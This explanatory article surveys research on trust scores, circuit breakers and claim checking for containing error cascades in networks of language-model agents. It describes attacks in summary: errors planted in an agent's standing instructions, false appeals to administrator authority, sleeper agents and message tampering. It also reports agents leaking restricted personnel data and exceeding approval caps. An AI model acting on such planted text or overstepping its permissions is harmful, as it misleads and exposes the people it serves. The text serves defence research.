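# Trust scores and circuit breakers in networks of AI agents

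## How one agent's error spreads through a network

Trust scores and circuit breakers are safeguards for groups of AI agents that work together. Here, an agent is a program built on a language model that plans and acts through tools and messages. It can search a mailbox, write to a calendar, book a train, or ask another agent to do any of these. Several agents that read each other's messages, files or results form an agent network. Companies build such networks to split a job among specialised agents, partly in the hope that the agents will check each other's work. Often the agents don't, and tend instead to accept each other's output as correct, so one agent's mistake becomes the starting point for work by several others.

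A cascade is the spread of one agent's fault to other agents that use its output, directly or through others. For example, a scheduling agent in a small office misreads a client's email and enters a meeting for Thursday instead of Tuesday. One agent reads the calendar and buys a train ticket for Thursday, and another reserves a room. A third writes to the client's assistant to confirm Thursday. A fourth compiles the week's briefing from the calendar and the confirmation, which look like two separate sources for the same date. A cascade can start without an attacker, but an attacker could also start one by hiding an instruction in the original email.

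Three layouts recur in the research. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next and nothing flows back. In a star, a central agent (the hub) hands out work and collects results, and the outer agents (the leaves) don't communicate directly. In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's output. The office is roughly a star with the scheduling agent at its hub.

A trust score is a number that estimates how reliable an agent is. Operators use it to give an agent's output less weight, restrict what the agent may do, or exclude it. After a few wrong entries, the scheduling agent's score would fall. Below some threshold (the score at which a restriction begins or an alarm fires), the operator might isolate the agent by cutting its links so that others no longer receive its output. An anomaly detector is a rule or model that raises an alarm at unexpected behaviour, such as a calendar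 entry with a day that isn't in the email it was based on. A circuit breaker automatically interrupts calls, agents or a whole workflow when a set condition holds. The term came from electrical wiring into ordinary software, where a breaker has three states (closed, open and half-open). It also refers to an unrelated method of training a single model to break off harmful output.

Stopping the whole network is easy but usually wrong, because it also stops work that the fault has not affected. The same office network may be paying invoices that have nothing to do with the meeting, and a good response leaves this healthy work running. To find out what the fault did affect, an operator needs a provenance graph, a record of which agent used which output. The operator can then trace the wrong entry to the ticket, the room and the confirmation.

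A detector can miss a harmful item, or it can produce a false positive by flagging a legitimate one. Suppose the agents write 1,000 calendar entries in a month, 10 of them wrong, and a detector flags 9 of the wrong entries along with 50 correct ones. Its recall, the share of harmful items flagged, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of legitimate items flagged, is about 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 15%, because only 9 of the 59 flagged entries are wrong. The false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per run. If each call has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a run of 20 calls has a 64% chance of at least one.

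### A model of the spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model of contagion to agent networks. It follows one false claim, such as "the meeting is on Thursday", through a network in rounds, where sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. An agent has adopted the claim if its output implies the claim or would not hold up without it. An agent that mentions Thursday only to reject it therefore doesn't count.

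The model has three ingredients. Transmission, β, is the probability that one agent holding the claim passes it to one reader in one round. Correction, δ, is the rate at which agents drop the claim again, whether through self-correction, outside checks or plain forgetting. The connection matrix A is a grid with a row and a column for every agent, in which the entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 if it does not. The update from one round to the next is

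sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · fᵢ(t)

The left-hand part of the sum is what remains of the old belief after correction. The rest is new adoption: the probability that the agent did not yet hold the claim, times the probability fᵢ that at least one of the agents it reads has just passed it on. Xie and colleagues assume that each of these agents makes one independent attempt per round. An attempt by agent j fails with probability 1 − β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t), all of them fail with the product of those numbers, and so

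fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · aᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t))

Early on, when every sᵢ is small, two simplifications apply. The factor 1 − sᵢ is close to 1, and the product formula is close to a plain sum, β times the total of the sⱼ over the agents that i reads. The update becomes

sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + β · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t)

The spectral radius ρ(A), the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, measures how the layout affects the sum over the long run. If every agent starts with some error, and in each round its new amount is the total held by the agents it reads, then over many rounds the network's total error is multiplied by an average of ρ(A) per round. In a mesh of six, each agent reads five others, so the factor is 5. In a star with four leaves, each leaf takes on the hub's error in one round and the hub adds up the four copies in the next, so the error is multiplied by 4 over two rounds,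 or by an average of 2 per round.

Once the error has settled into its fastest-growing pattern, the sum for each agent equals ρ(A) times the agent's own value. Substituting this gives sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ + βρ(A)) · sᵢ(t), so the growth factor per round is

g = 1 − δ + βρ(A)

The error grows when g exceeds 1, which is the same as saying that βρ(A) exceeds δ.

For a mesh, Xie and colleagues fitted a transmission rate β of 0.37 and a correction rate δ of 0.025. In a mesh of six agents, these values make g equal to 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 5, or about 2.8. If every agent starts with a 1% chance of holding the wrong date, the full equation gives chances of roughly 3%, 8%, 20%, 45% and 76% over the next five rounds. To get g below 1 with the same correction rate, β must fall below 0.025 ÷ 5 = 0.005, so checks on the messages would have to block almost 99% of the transmission.

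The other options look worse. Better correction alone can't stop the growth, because βρ(A) is 1.85 and δ can't exceed 1. Even if agents dropped every false claim after one round, they would pick it up again from the others faster than they lost it. Isolating agents stops the growth only if the operator breaks every loop in the network, because any loop, however small, has a spectral radius of at least 1, which is enough for growth at the fitted values.

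These numbers are somewhat suspect because they come from five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials per layout, and because the "error" was a random codeword. An agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. Agents have no reason to correct a codeword, since it is neither true nor false, so the tiny δ probably understates how often they would correct a claim they can check. Even doubling δ to 0.05 would still leave about 97% of transmission to block.

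Xie and colleagues treat the fitted β as a property of the agents, separate from the layout, but it is 0.92 in the chain, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh. Perhaps an agent that reads four messages is influenced less by each one. If so, a larger mesh would have a lower β, and the calculation above somewhat overstates the danger of adding agents.

### Where the growth condition fails

A one-way chain never meets the condition for growth. When the passing-on exercise is repeated in a chain of five agents, the error moves one step per round and disappears after the last agent. The spectral radius ρ(A) is 0, so βρ(A) is 0 for any β. The table compares this with the measurements; ρ(A) and g are calculated from the layouts and the fitted values.

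| Layout, five agents | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Growth factor g | Share of agents infected after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.46 | 98% |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.34 | 100% |
| Chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 92% |

With g just under 1, the chain's error should fade by half a percent a round, but 92% of the agents had the codeword by the end. These results are consistent because the spectral radius describes what happens over many rounds, and a chain of five agents finishes after four handovers. The error isn't amplified as it moves down the chain, but at β = 0.92 a single pass carries it to the fifth agent with probability 0.92⁴, about 72%, and that agent may be the one that emails the client.

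Xie and colleagues do not discuss the case where ρ(A) is zero. They check the threshold only on a star and a mesh, and they describe the related ratio βρ(A)/δ as a theoretical heuristic that offers no guarantee for deployment. But two of the six software frameworks in their experiments run as chains, as do many office processes. For chains, an operator should ignore ρ(A) and instead estimate how likely each link is to pass an error on and count the links.

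Treating errors as a disease has a further limit. Motter and Yang (2017), in *The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades*, argue that cascades in power grids, food webs and markets differ from epidemics. Failures among neighbours reinforce each other. A power station may never fail when only one connected station has failed, but fail when several have, whereas even one sick contact brings some chance of catching flu. A station can also fail when none of its close neighbours has, and one station's failure can do far more damage than the average failure.

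Agents plausibly do all of this. An agent might ignore one odd date, then accept it once the calendar and the confirmation agree. A network of such agents would look safe in the early rounds, which are the only ones g describes, but the error would spread later. An error can also affect agents that never read the wrong entry. If the booking agent takes the last free room on Thursday, another team's agent has to move its own meeting. The contagion model has no term for either effect. Its matrix A captures part of a hub's outsized influence, but the model gives every agent in a network the same β.

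### Measurements in six frameworks

The codeword test was for calibration. To test real agent software, Xie and colleagues planted a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the standing instructions of the agent that receives incoming work. They used six frameworks (toolkits for building agent networks), with three or four agents in each. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes. In five of the six, every agent ended up infected; in LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. Several of the teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the error.

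How fast an error spreads matters as much as how far. In the LangGraph star, infection was already high by the second message step, and in the meshes it was high by the third at the latest. Motter and Yang point out that real-time detection helps only if collecting and processing the data takes less time than the cascade. In networks like these, a detector that scores agents on a batch of twenty messages would catch the error only after it had spread widely.

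In a star network, an error spreads much further from the hub than from a leaf. Infection reached 100% in both CrewAI and LangGraph when the error started at the hub, but only 15.9% and 9.7% respectively when it started at a leaf. One agent in a team of four is already 25%, so presumably the leaf itself often failed to carry the error forward, or the count leaves it out. In the office, a wrong date from the scheduling agent reaches everyone, while a wrong date inside the room-booking agent mostly stays there. If checking is limited, it should therefore start with the hub.

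Xie and colleagues also report "consensus inertia", the idea that late correction is harder. On average, a correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of polluted work, one at step 4 after 2.9, and one at step 6 after 3.9. These figures show how much wrong material there is to clean up, but they are weaker evidence of consensus inertia than they seem, because that material would grow with delay even if agents accepted every correction immediately.

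The near-total infection rates depend heavily on how the error enters the network. An agent's standing instructions are about the most authoritative text it reads, so it is more likely to accept an error placed there. When the researchers instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final product. The rate was between 0% and 11.7% in 17 of 18 combinations of framework and task type, and 46.7% in the other (MetaGPT on mathematics problems). When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, the success rate outside CrewAI rose to between 85% and 100%, which suggests that agents in these frameworks resist errors until they are given a reason to believe them.

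### When later steps catch the error

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *EAIR*. They built five simulated office workflows and ran each on ten language models, for 1,158 runs in all. They planted no malicious instructions. The failures arose from ordinary work under pressures such as deadlines and sales targets.

In a workflow that closely resembles the calendar example, agents turn a meeting transcript into a deal summary, a customer record, a forecast and finally an email to the customer. The transcript records that a finance manager is personally inclined to support a discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. In one run, a summary omitted the qualification, the customer record then listed the request as reviewed, and the email announced an approved discount. The meaning drifted in this way at some step in 96 of 150 runs, and in 60 of those 96 a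 later step stopped the error before it reached the customer. The sales agent stopped 35 of those 60 when deciding whether to send the email. By a separate count, 38 of the 150 runs ended with an email that misstated the discount's status.

The error often died out here, which it almost never did in the frameworks above, but partly because agents left work unfinished. When Ma and colleagues removed the time pressure, wrong emails fell from 9 in 30 runs to 5, but correct emails also fell, from 12 to 8, because the sales agent left more than half of all emails unsent. Another change to the workflow also cut wrong emails to 5 but raised correct ones to 16, so comparing the two changes requires counting correct emails as well as wrong ones.

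Other workflows had no such gate. In one, an agent asked a specialist agent for personnel information on behalf of someone who lacked permission to see all of it. Across 90 runs, the specialist disclosed restricted details in 73 cases, and the relaying agent passed them on in 70 of those. The specialist had a channel for asking what the requester was allowed to see, but never used it for that. In another workflow, 149 of 240 contract reviews bypassed the only reviewer with access to the company's policy, though the failure continued through to approval in only 6 runs.

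The difference between 60 of 96 and 3 of 73 arises mainly because the sales agent could decline while the relay only forwarded messages. The layout of the network has little to do with it. In the contagion model, this means the correction rate δ varies across the network. Correction happens at the few steps where an agent has both the information and the authority to refuse, and δ is close to zero elsewhere. This also fits the results for plain claims and claims backed by a false appeal to company policy, since the false appeal removes the reader's grounds for refusing.

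In one of the five workflows, the failure involved no false claim. Several service agents each gave credits to the same customer within their own approval limits, but they had no shared running total, and in 47 of 60 runs the combined credits exceeded the company's cap. Because each credit was within limits, no agent's trust score would fall, and a detector that watches one agent at a time would flag nothing.

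Repairs of that kind worked well in a small test. Ma and colleagues had one agent diagnose each failure from the logs, another change the workflow, and a third review the change before a rerun. In 20 fresh runs per workflow with a single model, the targeted failure recurred in 3 of 100 runs, all in the discount workflow. The repair to the personnel workflow passed the requester's permissions along with the request, and the 20 reruns completed the task without improper disclosure. This is promising, but 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

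The diagnosing agent's results also show that whether an alarm is false depends on who decides what counts as legitimate work. Given 100 logged runs, the agent reported a problem in all 44 that contained the failure under study (100% recall), but also in 33 of the 56 that did not. If all 33 were false alarms, the false positive rate would be 59%. Ma and colleagues treat them as possible discoveries of other faults, and in a later batch they judged most of the extra findings to be real problems of some kind.

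### Five views on containing a fault

Researchers and engineers disagree about where to intervene. One group would score each agent on its record and isolate the low scorers, assuming that a bad agent's record will reveal it over time. Others consider agent ratings irrelevant and would check the messages and claims themselves, as Xie and colleagues do with a layer that screens each claim in transit. Engineers with a background in ordinary software favour fixed limits on things like spending, repeated calls or error counts, and halt the work when it crosses one. A fourth approach uses the provenance graph to trace a fault to everything that used it and stops only that. The last keeps a doubtful agent running but removes its permissions in steps. The scheduling agent, for example, might first lose the right to email clients, then the right to change the calendar, and finally the right to run.

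## Scoring agents on their record and isolating low scorers

Scoring agents takes little extra work because an agent network already logs its messages and results. An operator who marks each finished job as good or bad can keep a running score for every agent without knowing what went wrong. A rule that compares calendar entries with the original emails would catch the scheduling agent's wrong Thursday but miss a room that is too small for the meeting. With scoring, either mistake lowers the agent's score, even if nobody thought to write a rule for it.

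A record can also make a mediocre detector useful. Suppose a detector flags 80% of a bad agent's messages and 10% of an honest agent's, and that the flags are independent. An operator who isolated agents after a single flag would soon isolate most of the honest ones. If the operator instead waits for 20 messages and isolates any agent with at least 10 flags, the chance of isolating an honest agent is about 7 in a million, and the chance of missing a bad one is about 1 in 1,800.

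Isolation also stops everything the agent would have sent later, while the other agents keep working. Every loop in a star passes through the hub, so isolating a faulty hub ends the error's growth in Xie and colleagues' contagion model. Healthy work can continue if a spare agent takes over the hub's job. But in a six-agent mesh, the operator would have to isolate five agents to break every loop, and removing only the agent that started the error leaves the copies that others already hold.

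### Counting good and bad outcomes

Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail's beta reputation score (2002) treats an agent's reliability as an unknown probability p that its next outcome is good, and averages over the values p could have. Unlike the share of good outcomes, this score is defined before an agent's first job and stays below 100% after one good job.

Before any evidence, every p between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. If outcomes are independent, an agent with reliability p produces a given sequence of r good and s bad outcomes with probability pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the same expression gives the relative weight of each value of p once the operator has seen the outcomes. These weights form a beta distribution, hence the name. The score is the weighted average of p:

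score = ∫ p · pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and over that range ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp equals a! b! ÷ (a + b + 1)!. The top integral is therefore (r + 1)! s! ÷ (r + s + 2)! and the bottom one is r! s! ÷ (r + s + 1)!. Dividing leaves

score = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

An agent's score is the share of good outcomes on its record, calculated as if every agent began with one good and one bad outcome. A new agent therefore scores 0.5, and one good outcome raises its score to 0.67.

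The formula gives a job from last year as much weight as one from this morning, so a long good record hides a recent change. The usual remedy is a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. The operator multiplies both r and s by λ before adding each new outcome. With λ = 0.9, an outcome from ten jobs ago counts about a third as much as a new one, and r + s never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − λ) = 10.

If an agent has 40 good outcomes followed by 5 bad ones, its score without forgetting falls from 41/42 = 0.98 to 41/47 = 0.87. With λ = 0.9, the 40 good outcomes shrink to r = 9.85, for a score of 0.92. After the five bad ones, r is 5.82 and s is 4.10, so the score is 6.82/11.91 = 0.57. An operator who isolates agents below 0.6 would therefore isolate a newly compromised agent with this record after its fifth bad job if scores use forgetting, but only after 27 bad jobs in a row if they don't.

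But if the calendar service goes down and five of an honest scheduling agent's entries fail to save, its score also drops to 0.57 and the operator isolates it. The formula treats outcomes as independent, so it counts one outage as five separate pieces of evidence. Slower forgetting doesn't help much, because it also delays isolating a compromised agent. With λ = 0.95, it takes nine bad outcomes instead of five to push a score below 0.6, so the honest agent isn't isolated after the outage, but a compromised agent gets four more jobs. Leaving out failures that the tool caused would work, but the operator would have to diagnose each failure, and scoring was appealing partly because it avoided that.

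The cut-off also needs an exception for new agents, which start below it with a score of 0.5. An isolated agent produces no new outcomes, so it can't raise its score by performing well. Even if its old counts decay to zero, its score only returns to 0.5, which is still below the cut-off.

### Pooling ratings with EigenTrust

A single operator can count outcomes in a small office, but in a large mesh each agent has dealt with only some of the others, so it may be useful to combine what they know. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, solved this problem for file-sharing networks, where strangers swapped files, some of them fake.

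Each member i starts with a local rating of every member j it has dealt with. This is sᵢⱼ, the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. The next step sets negative ratings to zero and divides by the total:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) ÷ Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

After this normalisation, each member has one unit of trust to hand out, so it can't gain influence by giving very high ratings to members it favours. A drawback is that a member with a terrible record and a stranger both get zero trust.

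The algorithm then averages these ratings repeatedly. Every member's global score t starts out equal, and each round replaces it with the ratings the member receives, weighted by the scores of those who gave them:

tₖ ← Σⱼ cⱼₖ · tⱼ

A good rating from a trusted member therefore counts for more. Repeating the step is the same kind of calculation that produced ρ(A) for the spread of errors, but normalisation keeps the total at 1. In a well-connected network, the scores settle into the principal eigenvector of the ratings, which gives EigenTrust its name.

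The averaging can give a group far too much trust when its members rate only each other. Suppose agent B gives all its trust to A, and A gives 80% to B and 20% to C. C and D give all their trust to each other, perhaps because they run on the same model and share its blind spots. Each agent starts with a score of 0.25. C and D together hold 0.55 of the trust after one round, 0.60 after two, and eventually all of it, because A keeps giving trust to C, and neither C nor D gives any back.

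Kamvar and colleagues prevent this with pre-trusted peers, a few members that the network's founders have reason to trust from the outset. In every round, a fixed fraction a of all trust goes back to them:

tₖ ← (1 − a) · Σⱼ cⱼₖ · tⱼ + a · pₖ

where pₖ is member k's share of the pre-trust. If A and B are pre-trusted equally and a is 0.2, C and D end up with 30% of the trust instead of all of it. If a is 0.5, they get 9%. The protection depends on the operator choosing the right agents to trust at the start, and a high value of a makes the result mostly a restatement of that choice.

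In simulations, Kamvar and colleagues found that members who used the scores to choose their sources downloaded far fewer fake files, and that the network in effect isolated the malicious members. Isolating agents below a fixed score is harder because EigenTrust scores add up to 1. The average score is 0.2 in a network of five agents and 0.02 in a network of fifty, so the operator has to adjust the threshold whenever agents join or leave.

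The larger difficulty in applying EigenTrust to AI agents is getting accurate local ratings. Someone who downloads a song can play it and hear that it is a fake, but the agent that buys a train ticket for Thursday receives a well-formed calendar entry and has no sign that anything is wrong. It would therefore rate the scheduling agent as satisfactory. Systems for language-model agents need another source of evidence, and they differ mainly in which source they use.

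### A jury of other agents

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, have agents judge one another. They designed the system against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger sets them off. A small language model first screens each instruction that one agent sends to another. It lets clearly harmless instructions through and refers the rest to a jury. The system picks jurors whose role fits the subject and whose own trust score is high enough. Juror j returns an estimate of the risk and a confidence Cⱼ, both between 0 and 1. A risk above 0.85 counts as a vote to block (Dⱼ = 1), and any other estimate as a vote to pass (Dⱼ = 0). The overall risk is the weighted share of votes to block,

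Risk = Σⱼ Dⱼ · Tⱼ · Cⱼ ÷ Σⱼ Tⱼ · Cⱼ

where Tⱼ is the juror's current trust score. The jury works only if most of its members are honest, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The confidence weights are another soft spot, since Lee, Yun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, point out that self-reported confidence is open to manipulation.

The audit result then updates the sender's score, which is a beta score with uneven weights. The score is T = α ÷ (α + β), where α and β are the running totals of good and bad evidence. A safe message adds ω to α, and an unsafe one adds ω · Ψ to β. ω is larger for critical tasks, and Ψ is a penalty much greater than 1, so an agent loses trust faster than it gains it. When T falls below 0.3, the system isolates the agent and starts a clean replica, which takes over the same role and connections but not the old agent's memory. Li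 and colleagues found the 0.3 threshold by grid search, trying many combinations of settings and keeping the best one.

They tested DynaTrust on programming tasks with harmful requests mixed in at a ratio of one to five, using four frameworks and five language models. It blocked 92.4% of attacks. AgentShield, an earlier defence that looks at each interaction separately, blocked 48.7%. A stricter variant that isolated an agent after one failed check blocked 94.8%, but at a high price to legitimate work:

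| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks flagged | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

Li and colleagues also ran the system without its trust record, keeping the screening model and the jury. The share of attacks blocked fell to about 80%, and the false positive rate per task rose to about 6.6%, averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model. This is good evidence for scoring agents on their record, because the record alone accounts for the difference.

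The 2.2% counts legitimate tasks, though, and says little about how many honest agents DynaTrust isolates. The update rule allows a rough estimate. If the jury wrongly condemns a fraction f of an honest agent's messages, the agent's score settles near

T ≈ (1 − f) ÷ (1 − f + Ψ · f)

which is below 0.3 whenever f exceeds 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 · Ψ). With Ψ = 10, the agent is safe as long as fewer than 19% of its messages draw a false alarm. With Ψ = 100 the limit is 2.3%, about the rate that Li and colleagues measured per task. They specify only that Ψ is much greater than 1, so the risk to honest agents could be negligible or serious.

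A low Ψ also keeps bad agents in the network longer. In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper's score dropped visibly at turns 7 and 34, but the system did not isolate it until turn 69. The jury could block individual messages in the meantime, but the response was still much slower than the rapid collapse of trust that Li and colleagues say a single malicious action can cause.

In the same case study, the replica reached a score of about 0.95 within a few turns and blocked a further attack at turn 89. Starting afresh with a replica should fix any fault in the agent's memory. But the replica inherits the old agent's role description and presumably runs on the same model, so it would also have any fault in either. Xie and colleagues planted their outdated notice in an agent's standing instructions, and a replica with those instructions would probably make the same mistake.

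### Test questions with known answers

An operator can also measure reliability directly by giving agents questions whose answers are already known. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), the system's owner asks each agent 10 warm-up questions and squares its accuracy to get a trust weight. An agent with 8 right answers gets 0.8² = 0.64, and one with 5 gets 0.25. In the agents' prompts, the owner labels each incoming message with its sender's weight and instructs the agents to add up the weights behind each answer and choose the answer with the highest total, even against a simple majority. The method has no cutoff score, and even low scorers keep their links to other agents.

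To explain why weights matter, Abedini and colleagues use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. After enough rounds of discussion, an ordinary agent's view is a mixture. A fraction ψ of it comes from the weighted average of its neighbours' views, and the remaining 1 − ψ from what it believed at the start. An attacker never changes its view. In a mesh of N agents where everyone gives the attacker weight w, the attacker's share of the group's final average view is

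share = 1/N + w · (N − 1) · ψ ÷ (N · (1 − ψ · (1 − w)))

With six agents, ψ = 0.8 and equal weights (w = 0.2), one attacker determines 54% of the outcome. If a low trust score cuts the attacker's weight to 0.05, that share falls to 31%.

For a star with the attacker at the hub, the share is 1/N + ψ · (N − 1)/N, or 83% with the same numbers. It does not depend on the weight w, because each leaf takes input only from the hub and has no other source to shift its trust to. In an office organised around one scheduling agent, down-weighting that agent would do little unless its readers could also see the original emails.

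Abedini and colleagues tested the warm-up weights on multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool suits a request. One agent in each network was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. They measured how often honest agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one. Across five models, this rate was between 9% and 49% without a defence, and the weights cut it to between 2% and 21%. Another version skipped the warm-up, started every agent at 0.5 and updated the scores on a random fifth of the questions. It helped on four of the five models, but on MiniMax M2.5 the rate rose from 10% to 16%.

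The attacker was easy to spot in the warm-up test because it already gave wrong answers there. An attacker that answers correctly during the warm-up can earn a high weight and keep it when it later attacks, because the weights are frozen. The short test may also give honest agents low weights by chance. An agent that is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 6 or fewer of 10 questions right, for a weight of at most 0.36, and a 38% chance of getting at least 9 right, for a weight of at least 0.81. Squaring the accuracy widens such gaps between equally good agents. Abedini and colleagues do not count how often honest agents received low weights.

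### Attention patterns as evidence

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces A-Trust, a scoring method based on a language model's attention weights. These weights determine how much each word draws on the others when the model processes a text. They come from many separate components, called heads, each with its own pattern. A-Trust uses the paper's findings that untrustworthy messages tend to receive more attention than ordinary ones and that different heads respond to different kinds of problem.

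A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads every message together with its context. For each attention head, A-Trust averages the attention the message receives across the model's layers. Six simple classifiers turn these averages into probabilities that the message fails on factual accuracy, logic, relevance, bias, clarity or language quality. He and colleagues trained the classifiers on their own collection of more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message fails in exactly one of the six ways. Scoring a message takes about 0.4 seconds, compared with almost 12 seconds when they asked a language model to rate it in words.

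If any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message. He and colleagues set each threshold on their own collection, using the rates of correct decisions minus the rates of wrong ones. This equals twice the difference between recall and the false positive rate per message, so it gives the two kinds of error equal weight and does not account for how rare bad messages are. In a network where only 1% of messages are bad, a detector with 85% recall and an 8% false positive rate per message would be wrong about roughly nine of every ten messages it blocked.

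Factual accuracy was the hardest to judge. Its classifier flagged 33% of the messages that had no factual error, so He and colleagues pass uncertain cases to a Gemini model that can search the web. Searching may be fine for physics questions, but it would not help with the meeting, since the correct day appears only in a private email.

He and colleagues present, as an illustration, a rule that removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over its last 20 queries were flagged for breaking a threshold. In their tests, the rule identified every malicious agent and removed no honest agent in runs without an attack. The second result is unsurprising, because only 7% to 10% of messages were flagged in those runs and an honest agent would almost never reach 80%. An agent that corrupts half its messages could also stay in the network indefinitely.

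He and colleagues also compromised up to three of the four agents in a mesh. In one attack, an intruder altered messages to make the team refuse to answer. With three compromised agents, this worked on 97.2% of physics questions without a defence and on 28.4% with A-Trust (the second figure is from the results table; the paper's text puts it below 25%). Three other attacks were meant to produce wrong answers. A-Trust reduced the error rate from 70–77% to 49–54%, compared with about 40% for an undefended team with no attacker. Having honest agents in the minority is less of a problem here than for a jury, because a model outside the team produces the scores. In this experiment, He and colleagues tested the blocking of messages and did not report which agents the system would have removed.

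### Dividing credit for a joint answer

Sometimes an operator can judge only the final result of a team's work. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start from a reward R between −1 and 1 for the team's answer and divide it among the agents. Each agent begins with a credibility of 0.5, which changes after every question according to

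new credibility = old credibility · (1 + η · k · R)

where k is the agent's contribution to the answer and η sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.5, an agent that contributed 0.4 to a completely wrong answer drops from 0.5 to 0.5 · (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. An agent that had no influence on the answer keeps its score. Credibility determines how much weight an agent's answers get, and the system isolates no one.

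For agents that work separately, Ebrahimi and colleagues measure contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They take every possible group of the other agents, add the scored agent's answer, and record how much the reward changes. The agent's contribution is a weighted average of those changes. In a team of five, this means 16 comparisons per agent. When agents talk to each other, each group would have to repeat its discussion without the missing members, which usually takes too much computation, so a judge model reads the conversation and estimates the contributions instead.

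In the main experiments, three of five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5% for teams built on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 23% to about 42% for teams built on Llama 3.2 3B. But simple majority voting did better than the scores on these problems, even though most of the voters were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that some adversaries moved to the right answer during the discussion, and that the judge sometimes misread the mathematics and gave adversaries undeserved credit.

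The results depended heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B as judge, the Qwen team's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 54%. On a sample of 50 programming tasks, which even GPT-4o mini graded poorly, teams with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%, while a single agent solved 32%. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that an operator with a judge good enough to score the agents might do better to have the judge do the task. This objection is strongest when the judge has to work out the answer itself, and weaker when checking is easier than doing, for example when software tests can show whether a program works.

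### Honest agents that pass on an error

| System | Evidence for the score | Who computes it | Threshold | Honest agents wrongly isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaTrust | Audits of each instruction by a screening model and a jury | The defence system, from the jurors' votes | 0.3, from a grid search | No count; 2.2% of legitimate tasks flagged |
| Warm-up weights | Accuracy on 10 questions with known answers | The system's owner | None | Isolates no one; no count of low weights for honest agents |
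| A-Trust | A separate model's attention to each message | A central trust manager | Message thresholds fitted to the training collection; removal above 80% over 20 queries | None in runs without an attack; no count under attack |
| Credibility scoring | Reward for the team's answer and each agent's contribution | A Shapley calculation or a judge model | None | Isolates no one; no count of low scores for honest agents |

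The missing counts matter most during a cascade, when honest agents produce bad output because they relied on another agent's. In the office example, the train ticket, the room and the confirmation are all wrong, although only the scheduling agent misread anything. Suppose each agent has 40 good outcomes on record and the scheduling agent then gets five dates wrong in a row. If the operator records a bad outcome for every agent whose result was wrong, each agent's beta score with forgetting falls to 0.57. With a cut-off of 0.6, the operator would isolate all of them for one agent's mistakes.

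Under the opposite policy, only the agent that introduced a fault is penalized, so a reviewer that approves another agent's wrong date escapes blame even though it failed at its job. Contribution scores are meant as a compromise, but they depend on how a judge reads a conversation in which several agents may repeat the same claim. It would be fairer to penalize an agent for passing on an error only if it had the information and authority to catch it, as the sales agent did in Ma and colleagues' discount workflow. To apply this rule, the operator has to check the claims themselves to find out which were already wrong when the agent received them.

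## Checking messages and claims instead of rating agents

A trust score describes an agent's messages on average, but particular messages cause the damage, so an operator who can tell which claims were already wrong has much less need for trust scores. In the office example, the agent that bought the train ticket did its job properly, so a high trust score would only have given the wrong date more weight. Unreliable agents also send true claims. If the scheduling agent gets one entry in five wrong, isolating it discards the four correct ones.

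Checking messages also works on an agent's first day, and it can catch a sleeper agent with a spotless record. The operator can block one false claim and leave the agent running with all its links. In the contagion model of Xie and colleagues, this lowers the transmission rate β without changing the network's layout. But a checker needs some way to recognise bad messages, either by learning what they tend to look like or by comparing each claim with evidence.

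### Learning to recognise an attack

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on conversations in which the attackers are known. After each round of messages, G-Safeguard represents the network as a graph with a node for every agent and an edge for every channel between two agents. An embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, converts everything agent i has written so far into a vector hᵢ and the messages between agents i and j into a vector eᵢⱼ.

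A graph neural network then updates the node vectors several times:

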